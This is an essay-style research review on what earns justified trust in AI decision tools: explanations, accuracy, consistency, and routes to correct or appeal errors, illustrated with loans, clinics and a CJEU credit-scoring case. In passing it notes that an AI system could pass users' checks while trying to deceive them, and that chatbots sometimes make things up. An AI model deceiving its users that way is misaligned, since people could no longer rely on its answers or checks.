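Professionals also have to answer for what they do. A doctor who changes a treatment because of an alert may have to give colleagues a better reason than "the computer recommended it." Some of the developers who tried SAFE felt similarly accountable for their code, and one pointed out that the assistant would not be held responsible for it. Nicolson and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires the people overseeing high-risk systems to be able to interpret the output correctly. This requirement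 seems to be based on the assumption that explanations will help them, but four of the ten clinicians in the ultrasound study did worse with explanations than without.

An explanation that helps justify a decision may also carry too much weight in an argument. A junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that these tools can become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. A nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse could then lose an argument to a colleague with a chart, even if the chart leaves out what the nurse has seen.

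Half of the intensive care staff wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional. The second version of SAFE offered explanations like this. The researchers could track how 16 participants used it, and only six of them ever opened the most detailed explanation. Showing details on request would save professionals from reading them in routine cases. But people are most likely to ask for an explanation when an answer surprises them, so a clinician who has made the same mistake as the AI is less likely to ask for one.

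## Does consistent, accurate behaviour earn more trust than explanation?

Accurate answers seem to earn more trust than explanations, at least when people can tell how accurate a tool is. In the few experiments that varied both, accuracy usually had the larger effect on how much people said they trusted the tool. Researchers know much less about consistency because they rarely separate it from accuracy.

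### Accuracy, consistency and stability

A loan tool is accurate if its recommendations are right, and consistent if it treats similar applications alike. It is stable if a new version behaves much like the old one. A tool can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a tool that declines every self-employed applicant is consistent but inaccurate, because many of those applicants would have repaid.

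Consistency is easier to check than accuracy. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, but a loan officer can submit the same application to an AI tool twice in one afternoon. If the tool approves it once and declines it once, one answer must be wrong. If it gives the same answer both times, the officer has learned little, because both answers could be wrong.

In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers recommend that people question AI systems as they already question each other. Users can ask for reasons, change an assumption, or point out that yesterday's answer was different. Chater and Myers also warn that a system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable, or even be trying to deceive its user.

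Stability matters because people learn where a tool tends to fail. *AI Trust* (De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues, 2023) reports a finding by Bansal and colleagues that an AI whose mistakes fit what users expect can help them more than one that is merely more accurate. Updates should therefore stay compatible with what users have learned about earlier versions.

Suppose a loan tool gets 90 of 100 applications right, and the ten it gets wrong are all the self-employed applicants. The officers know this, so they decide those ten cases themselves and get eight right, which brings the total to 98. The bank then installs a better version that gets 94 right, including all ten self-employed applicants, but makes six mistakes elsewhere. If the officers still decide the self-employed cases themselves, they again get eight right, and they accept the tool's six new mistakes. The total falls to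 92, although the tool has improved.

Trust questionnaires tend to combine accuracy, consistency and transparency in a single score. In the main questionnaire that de Brito Duarte and colleagues used, participants rate how reliable, predictable, consistent, skilled, capable, competent, precise and transparent the AI is, and the eight ratings are averaged. A higher score could therefore come from better answers, more consistent answers or just an interface that looks more transparent.

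### A mushroom game with a good and a bad AI

De Brito Duarte and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that varied both accuracy and explanation. They analysed data from 211 people who played a computer game about whether to eat or avoid 12 mushrooms. An AI made a recommendation for each mushroom, and players then found out whether they had decided well. Everyone played twice, once with an AI that was 96% accurate in testing and once with an AI that was 60% accurate. A third of the players saw LIME attributions, a third saw examples of changes that would have reversed the recommendation, and a third saw no explanation.

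| | No explanation | Examples of changes | LIME attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust score (0 to 7) | 4.50 | 4.60 | 4.98 |
| Followed the good AI | 84% | 84% | 93% |
| Followed the bad AI | 84% | 81% | 75% |

The researchers conclude that the AI's performance affected trust more than explanations did. They report effect sizes of 0.46 for performance and 0.033 for explanations, but this roughly 14-fold gap overstates how much more performance mattered. Each player used both AIs but saw only one type of display, so the analysis could remove differences in how trusting people were when comparing the AIs, but not the displays.

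The trust scores give a fairer comparison. The good AI averaged 5.34 and the bad one 4.05, a difference of 1.29 points. Compared with no explanation, LIME added 0.48 points and the examples of changes added 0.10, which was not significant. Performance still mattered most, but the two AIs were far apart in accuracy, at 96% and 60%. If trust rises steadily with accuracy, LIME raised it as much as 13 extra percentage points of accuracy would have. Some of that rise may have come from the question about transparency, since LIME made no significant difference when the researchers asked people directly how much they trusted the AI.

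Players' behaviour was more favourable to explanations. Those who saw no explanation followed the good and bad AIs equally often, despite reporting less trust in the bad one and receiving feedback after every mushroom. Those who saw LIME followed the good AI more often and the bad one less often. The researchers warn that explanations seem to lead to over-reliance when an AI performs poorly, but this result suggests the opposite. But they don't report whether the recommendations these players rejected were the wrong ones. They also say the LIME display showed how uncertain the prediction was, which may explain part of the benefit.

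The level of risk also affected trust. In the high-risk version, a second poisonous mushroom killed the player's character, while in the low-risk version the character only fell ill, and only after three. Higher risk lowered trust in the bad AI from 4.41 to 3.68 but had no significant effect on trust in the good one. It didn't change how often players followed either AI.

Accuracy even improved people's opinion of the explanations. Players rated the quality of the on-screen information at 4.85 with the good AI and 4.11 with the bad one, and felt they understood the good AI better. A questionnaire about explanations may therefore partly measure how well the tool performs.

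### Scores that were always too low

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to judge how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each CV and saw an algorithm's suitability score. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw bars showing how five features, such as final grade and English skills, affected each score.

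The researchers designed the bars to expose the mistakes. In one case, an applicant had above-average grades, fluent English and expert knowledge of office software, but the bars showed the grades and the English counting against the applicant. Anyone who compared the bars with the CV could have seen that something was wrong.

Trust averaged 2.97 out of 5 for the accurate scores and 2.53 for the inaccurate ones. When people gave their own ratings, they moved an average of 27 points away from the inaccurate scores on a 100-point scale, compared with 15 for the accurate scores. The explanations had almost no correlation with trust (−0.04). They made people feel they understood the algorithm better, and people who saw them stayed closer to the inaccurate scores. With accurate scores, the explanations made little difference.

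The paper reports an effect size of 0.03 for both accuracy and explanations in its analysis of how far people moved from the scores. The accuracy figure looks like a misprint, because its test statistic implies about 0.53. As in the mushroom game, each person experienced both levels of accuracy but only one display, so 0.53 also overstates the difference between the effects of accuracy and explanations.

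Hunsicker and colleagues also asked participants whether each score was what they had expected. Statistically, the answers accounted for all of the effect of accuracy on trust and about 43% of its effect on how far people moved. This suggests that people judged the algorithm by comparing its score with their own impression of the CV. That works when their impression is right, but an accurate tool may lose trust when it corrects a mistaken user. This may be why Kizilcec's students trusted a grading system less when their grade was lower than they expected.

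People also made poor use of the accurate scores, since moving 15 points away from a correct score makes the final rating worse. However, "correct" here meant close to the average rating of six graduate students, and only 40% of the participants had experience as recruiters. Participants had little chance to notice that the algorithm's mistakes all went in the same direction. Someone who used it for months might learn to add points to its scores, a correction they couldn't learn if its mistakes were random.

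In an older experiment, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) similarly found that accuracy mattered more for trust than explanations did. Nonsensical explanations could reduce trust, and faithful ones did not persuade people to trust a bad model. The trust people reported also differed from the trust they showed in their behaviour, as it did among the mushroom players who saw no explanations.

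Few other experiments have varied the quality of the answers as well as the explanations. *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020) did so, but it was mainly about whether users could give feedback to the model.

### When nobody changes the tool

Surveys seem to support the same ranking, but they are weaker evidence. In *Understanding Trust in GenAI* (2026), Bilal, Öörni and Mezei showed 262 people, mostly students, a language model's response to an academic task, with a brief explanation. Trust correlated at 0.51 with how reliable people thought the AI was and at 0.36 with how well they thought it explained itself. Both figures are well above the average of 0.196 in the meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis.

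Everyone evaluated the same kind of standardised response, so the correlations reflect differences between people, not between better and worse tools. The trust scale also included the statement "I believe that GenAI provides reliable output", which would make trust correlate with perceived reliability even if people's trust had other sources. In Bilal and colleagues' study, people's intention to use the AI correlated slightly more strongly with explanation quality (0.64) than with reliability (0.60).

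People may also choose a tool before they have used it. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to imagine selecting an AI system for an organisation and to choose between more accurate systems and ones that were easier to understand. People favoured accuracy more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law.

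Having to justify the decision did not significantly change people's choices, which is surprising because professionals often say they want explanations to help them defend their decisions. But participants only imagined this responsibility, which is easier than facing a patient or a rejected applicant. Describing a system by its accuracy instead of its error rate didn't change the choice either, but it did affect how trustworthy people thought the system was. A tool that is right 95% of the time is also wrong 5% of the time, so this difference in trust came from the wording and not from the tool's behaviour.

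A stated accuracy figure can mislead even when it is true. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach distinguish a model's stated accuracy on data held back for testing from the accuracy people can expect in use. For example, a bank that buys a tool tested on customers in another country may find it much less accurate than stated.

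The choice between accuracy and transparency may also be less stark than it was in the experiment. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites research showing that some models simple enough to understand directly can compete with more opaque ones on accuracy.

### Trust learned through use

Kahr and colleagues tracked trust over a series of decisions. Participants estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The study varied the AI's accuracy (higher or lower) and its explanations (human-like or abstract).

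In one experiment, people trusted and relied on an accurate AI more than a less accurate one, and their trust in the accurate AI grew over the 20 cases. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the AI was accurate. A replication had similar results. Because everyone saw some kind of explanation, the experiment can't show whether explaining the advice was better than leaving it unexplained.

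Trust in earlier cases was also correlated with trust in later ones, so people who trust a tool early on may keep trusting it after some later mistakes. It is less clear how much a mistake reduces trust. Freel and colleagues (2025) note that some studies found a similar loss of trust after any noticeable error, however serious, while others found that the loss depends on whether people can detect the error and how they interpret it.

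Professionals also say they build trust through experience. Haas and colleagues showed a prototype that predicts worsening heart failure to 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Five of them said that trust takes a long time to develop and depends on continuous use, which explanations can support but can't replace. None of them had used the tool in practice, so they were describing how they expected to come to trust it. Most of the 15 also said that one of the explanations, a chart of SHAP bars, helped them judge when to trust a prediction, and ten said the chart matched their own clinical reasoning.

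In a study closer to real use, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched five psychologists at a Danish online clinic try a tool that predicts which of four treatments a patient needs (*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*). The psychologists compared the tool's predictions and explanations with their own assessments of four invented patients.

The psychologists' trust in the tool tended to grow as they used it. One said, "I think I trust it more because I agree with it", but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". They had seen no figures on how often the tool was right, and several wanted such evidence before relying on it. Once they trusted the tool, they paused when it disagreed with them but did not give up on it. They had learned how often it agreed with them, which Kelly and colleagues recognise could encourage confirmation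 bias.

Agreement can favour the worse of two tools. Suppose a loan officer is right on 80 of 100 applications. One tool makes exactly the same mistakes as the officer, so it agrees every time and is right 80% of the time. Another is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the officer's. The second tool agrees with the officer when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 74%

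An officer who judges the tools by how often they agree with the officer's own view will prefer the first, although the second would be more useful. To learn which is more accurate, the officer needs to find out what happened to the borrowers.

Explanations did help the psychologists in a way that agreement alone could not, by pointing them to evidence they could check in the patient's record. For one invented patient, the usual questionnaire totals were low and gave little guidance. The explanation showed that the tool had relied on the patient's answer that they had a phobia, and one psychologist replied, "Oh, didn't see that".

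### Is looking inside necessary at all?

In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) argues that understanding a model's internals is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Shen points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. People with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, then gradually stop as they learn that it works.

Shen's argument starts by defining what the AI is trusted to do. This "contract" sets out the tasks, the kinds of cases and the standard of success. For a loan tool, it might require at least 90% correct recommendations on applications from the bank's own customers, with no worse results for women than for men. Trustworthiness is then a probability:

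trustworthiness = P(the model meets the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

How much access to the model does someone need to estimate this? Shen describes four levels. At level 0, people don't know the model exists. At level 1, they know about it but can run it only in a limited way. At level 2, they can run it as often as they like, on any case, without seeing inside. At level 3, they can also see how it works.

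Someone with level 2 access can run the model on the cases in the contract and count how often it succeeds. Shen concludes that this is enough to evaluate trust without seeing inside the model. Seeing inside is also not enough for complex models, because nobody can reliably predict what a large program will do just by reading it. Shen compares this to medicine, where regulators want trials of a drug as well as a theory of why it should work.

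This argument concerns what a tester could do in principle, but most users can't test a model this way. A loan officer can't run the bank's tool on thousands of old applications, and doing so would be useless without records of which borrowers repaid. Shen accepts that testing can take enormous effort, and that inspecting a simple model may be enough to evaluate it without running it. The claim in the paper's full title, that running the model is both necessary and sufficient, therefore needs some qualification.

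The argument also treats a model as a fixed program that always gives the same output for the same input. Developers can make this true by controlling every source of randomness, but ordinary chatbot users usually can't. A company can also replace the model overnight, and test results for the old version may not apply to the new one.

Writing the contract is also difficult. A bank that tests overall accuracy may never think to test how its tool treats people who have recently changed their name. Shen grants that seeing inside a model can help when people haven't fully specified what they want, and that it can require much less data than testing.

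### What a good record can hide

A tool can have a spotless record and still fail badly on rare cases. If it makes a serious mistake with probability p on each case, the chance of seeing none in n cases is:

chance of a clean record = (1 − p)ⁿ

If serious mistakes occur in one of every 100 applications on average, an officer has a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100. The officer would need to see about 300 applications without a serious mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100. To be equally confident that it is below one in 10,000, the officer would need to see about 30,000, which is more than most officers will handle in years.

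Even this calculation depends on future cases resembling past ones and on the officer recognising every mistake. A loan tool with an excellent record during an economic boom may do badly in a recession. Shen gives a medical example in which developers tested some early models on one hospital's patients and wrongly concluded that they would work at another.

Looking inside a model can reveal such a problem before it causes a failure, as LIME did for the model that recognised wolves by the snow. Shen gives the example of an image model that identified chocolate sauce partly by the presence of a spoon. Someone who knows this can predict that the model will miss sauce when there is no spoon and report sauce when there is only a spoon, then test both predictions.

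Someone other than the user can inspect the model. A specialist could examine the loan tool, discover that it relies on postcodes, and have the bank fix it before an officer sees it. The officer would need to know what the specialist tested and found, without having to read a heatmap or a chart of activations. Chater and Myers, who favour questioning AI systems over studying their internal mechanisms, also accept that such study matters a great deal for safety.

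Shen separates trust in what an AI does from trust in the people who deploy it, and compares this to nuclear weapons. One country can be sure that another's weapons work but not trust how it will use them. Similarly, a loan officer may believe that a tool predicts defaults accurately but doubt that the bank will use it fairly.

Trust in people can also take the place of evidence about the tool. Some of the philosophy students who tried the logit lens said their trust came from talking to the workshop's organisers. Haas and colleagues cite interviews about a tool for diagnosing rare diseases in which people distinguished trust between patients, clinicians and developers from trust in the technology's accuracy. Shen sees a benefit in trust between people, because it can save a busy clinician from evaluating every tool alone. But a developer's good reputation won't stop a particular model from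 failing, and a specialist paid by the developer may have reasons to overlook a fault. Shen suggests regulation and more openness about engineering practices, but offers no experiment on whether either would help users trust the right tools.

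## Does a clear way to correct errors do more for trust than an explanation?

A clear way to correct errors may do more for trust than an explanation, but few experiments have compared the two directly. In those that did, being able to adjust a model's predictions made people more willing to use it, while seeing how it worked made little difference. A right to appeal made a loan decision seem fairer. In the clearest test of trust itself, a chance to correct the tool increased trust when the tool was weak but not when it was accurate.

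### Four ways to correct one decision

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked how the firm had reached its assessment, the information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good. These facts come from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court did not decide whether the refusal was a mistake, but suppose it was.

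An employee in the phone shop could edit the output by overriding the score and giving CK her contract. That would solve her problem in minutes, but another shop would still see the same score. The employee could also teach the system by reporting the score as wrong so the firm could improve its model. This might help later customers but come too late for CK.

CK can't do either, because she doesn't operate the tool. She could appeal to a person with the power to reverse the refusal, and EU data protection law gives people a right to contest many decisions that a machine makes alone. The company could also tell her what went wrong and what it has changed, for example that the model used an old address and that the company has corrected it and recalculated her score.

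Researchers have tested the first three routes alongside explanations in the same experiments. The comparison between the last route and explanations is mostly inferred from separate studies, many of them about robots.

### Adjusting a forecast

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, and rewarded accuracy. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This preference held even when they could make only very small changes.

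A tight limit on how far people can change a tool's forecasts can protect accuracy. Suppose the tool's forecasts are off by 15 points on average and a person's by 25. If the person uses the tool but can move each forecast by at most 5 points, the average error can't exceed 20 even if every change makes the forecast worse, so the person still does better than by rejecting the tool. But the limit also stops people from correcting large mistakes. A shop employee who could raise CK's score by only a few points might like the tool more but still have to refuse her.

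*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the test with 180 people and also varied whether they could see how the model worked. Among those who could adjust its predictions, 73.9% chose to rely on the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. Among those who could see how it worked, 63.9% chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who could not. Only the first difference was statistically significant. The researchers had expected transparency to increase reliance on the model, perhaps most among people who couldn't adjust its predictions.

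This is the most direct evidence that correction can do more than explanation, but both differences have a margin of error of about 14 points, so transparency could have had a moderate effect. The experiment also measured reliance, and someone might choose a model they don't trust because they can overrule it.

### Teaching the system

*No Explainability without Accountability* is closer to a test of trust. In two experiments, Smith-Renner and colleagues asked people to imagine sorting their boss's email with help from a model that labelled each message "hockey" or "baseball". Each experiment had 180 participants, who reviewed 20 emails. The model got five wrong in the first and two in the second.

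Half the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each label. Some could correct or confirm the label, some could suggest three better words, and the rest could give no feedback. With the weaker model, the following shares agreed that they would feel frustrated if they used it:

| | No feedback | Could correct the label | Could suggest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
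| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Both kinds of feedback also significantly raised trust, while explanations significantly lowered it. The lower trust may have been justified, because the highlighted words were often poor reasons for the label and the model was trained on only 16 emails.

Explanations lowered trust whether or not people could respond to them, and feedback raised it even when people saw no explanation. The researchers found no significant interaction between explanation and feedback, so the results don't quite support the conclusion that people accept an explanation only if they can act on it.

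The extra trust also didn't come from improvements to the model. The researchers told participants that the model would learn from their feedback after the 20 emails, but didn't update it during the study. When they later applied the feedback, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 76.5% to about 84% with corrected labels and 86% with suggested words. Participants' hopes for improvement were therefore reasonable in this case, but their trust would have risen just as much if nobody had ever used their feedback.

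Among people who could not give the weaker model feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly label an email it had previously got wrong. Users who expect a model to improve without correction may see little need to report its mistakes.

With the more accurate model, neither feedback nor explanations had a clear effect on trust overall. But people who had to suggest words without seeing the model's words trusted it less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanations. One participant who could only correct labels doubted that telling the model it was wrong would help "without knowing how it made its mistake".

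*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports an experiment in which people corrected a simulated system for detecting objects in images. Correcting the system made people trust it less and think it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response. The researchers suspected that people remember mistakes better after spending time correcting them.

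The results of the same researchers' follow-up are less clear than its abstract suggests. In the first experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), 107 people reviewed 90 images from a face-detection system that was right 80% of the time. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also deleted and redrew the boxes around the faces. The abstract states that feedback lowered trust, but the test of trust found no significant difference between these groups. People who redrew the boxes did think the system had got worse over time. Two of the experiment's four groups came from the 2020 study, so it isn't an independent replication.

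In two further experiments, 144 online workers and 94 computer science students checked whether a system had correctly classified textbook passages as history or computer science. Some also chose the words that best showed a passage's subject. This feedback had no significant effect on trust in either experiment. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting obvious errors harms trust, while giving an opinion on which words matter does not.

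But whether an email is about hockey or baseball is also a matter of fact, and correcting those labels raised trust. Effort may matter more, since clicking on "hockey" is easier than redrawing a box around a face. The comparison groups also differed. The email experiments included people who could give no feedback, while everyone in the 2026 face experiment at least marked each result right or wrong.

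Trust probably also depends on what happens to the feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a decision more when someone considered their input, and less when someone asked for it and then ignored it. A button for reporting errors could therefore reduce trust if nobody acts on the reports.

### Appealing to a person

The experiments above involved people who use a tool. People like CK, who are affected by a tool's decisions, need a different way to correct errors. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, points out that most studies of explanations and fairness ignore whether people can contest the decision.

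Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested explanations and ways to correct errors together. Their 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had refused a loan. The researchers varied whether the bank explained how each factor affected the decision and what would have changed it, and whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm was unsure. Depending on the version, Kim had no way to contest the refusal, could object and send more information, or could ask for a different person to make a new decision.

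Explanations made the information Kim received seem fairer, and the right to contest made the process seem fairer. Having an employee check uncertain cases had no detectable effect on either. Each extra point in the rating of the process went with 0.87 more points of overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for the information. This favours the right to contest, but these figures are associations, and the study measured perceived fairness, not trust.

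Much of the gain came from a question about whether the decision could be corrected, and people who have just read that Kim can appeal will naturally answer yes. The right to appeal did less to make participants feel that Kim had a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, that rating averaged −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 when Kim could object and −0.65 when Kim could ask for a new decision-maker, so even with an appeal, participants still tended to think that Kim had little say.

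A formal right can also be slow to use. CK won a ruling in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to explain its assessment properly. The Vienna authorities then refused to enforce the ruling, and she was still pursuing the case when the Court of Justice of the European Union gave its judgment more than five years later.

### Fewer appeals, right or wrong

An explanation can also discourage people from appealing. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports the results on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation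 and 4.22 with one, and emotional trust was 2.72 without and 3.60 with. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

These changes are large compared with the small average link between explanations and trust in earlier research. The researchers attribute them mainly to people feeling that the court had treated them respectfully, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Respectful explanations are worth having, but a court can also give one for a wrong ruling.

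Whether fewer appeals are a good result depends on which appeals disappear, and the press release doesn't say whether the imagined ruling was right. Suppose a court makes 1,000 rulings against people, 100 of them wrong, and an appeal succeeds against 80% of the wrong rulings that people challenge:

| | Appeals against wrong rulings | Appeals against right rulings | All appeals | Wrong rulings corrected |
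|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 | 40 |
| Explanation reassures everyone equally | 40 | 360 | 400 | 32 |
| Explanation exposes mistakes | 85 | 315 | 400 | 68 |

Both explanations in this invented example cut appeals by a fifth. The first leaves eight more people with a wrong ruling, while the second helps 28 more people get theirs corrected. A court couldn't tell which kind of explanation it had by counting appeals alone. It would need to review a sample of rulings that nobody appealed.

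People's reactions to imagined rulings may also be a poor guide to how they behave when their home or money is at stake. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research, found no study of how AI affected people in UK justice settings when it helped to sort, advise on or decide their own cases.

### What an explanation must contain for an appeal

In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the main purpose of the right to information about an automated decision is to let people express their view and contest the decision. By that standard, an explanation should help people get errors corrected. It fails if it persuades someone with good grounds for an appeal to give up, however much it raises their trust.

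The Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, in a form she can easily understand. This is close to requiring a faithful explanation. The firm had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, but that didn't explain why she was refused despite apparently good credit. The firm must also explain any difference between the profile behind the refusal and the result it had sent her.

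An accurate explanation could still be useless to CK. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that the firm might instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

Suppose the firm tells CK that it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for two more years. If its records are right, she learns how to get a contract in future, but if she has already lived there for ten years, she has grounds for an appeal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) similarly distinguishes between seeking to reverse a decision one sees as correct, which researchers call recourse, and contesting a decision one sees as wrong.

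Information other than an explanation can also support an appeal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that someone revoke a decision, and gives the model's uncertainty as an example. If CK learned that the model had been very uncertain about her, she could argue that a person should review the decision, even without knowing the reasons for it.

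CK also has to rely on others to check that the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the firm to give CK the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could verify the account. The firm objected that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a firm making this objection must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A specialist can therefore examine the calculation without CK having to understand it.

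In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, the right to contest made the process seem fairer by about the same amount with or without an explanation, although the legal argument implies that explanations and appeals should work better together. One possible reason is that participants only had to judge whether Kim's treatment was fair and didn't have to write the appeal, which is when a person would notice that they didn't know what to argue.

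### Being told what changed

Even a successful appeal may not restore trust if the person expects the same mistake again. Research on repairing trust often tests apologies, explanations, denials and promises. According to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), combining an explanation with an apology is among the most effective ways for a robot to regain trust after a failure, and specific explanations work better than general admissions of fault. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared three kinds of apology from chatbots and found that people generally preferred those that explained the mistake, but disagreed about which apology was appropriate when the chatbot had made something up. The study had no group without an apology, so it can't show whether apologising helped.

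Verbal attempts to repair trust seem to work less well when mistakes continue. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the four strategies fully restored trust after repeated failures, although the robot may have failed again too soon for trust to recover. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that trust falls further when a robot breaks a promise to do better than when it fails after a simpler repair attempt.

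Correcting an error seems to do more for trust than explaining it. *Oops, I Did It Again* cites an experiment in which people trusted a robot significantly more when it tried to repair its mistake, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites research in which showing people that a system had improved raised trust above its starting level. However, these findings come from different experiments with different tasks and failures. A fair test would show everyone the same error and separately vary whether they receive an explanation and whether they see a working correction.

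An apology is also weak evidence that an AI system will behave differently. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), researchers let AI agents apologise to each other and offer compensation. Some pairs then cooperated, but others continued to act against each other. If Dun & Bradstreet's system sent CK a well-written apology, she would still need to see her new score, or apply for the contract again, to find out whether anything had changed.
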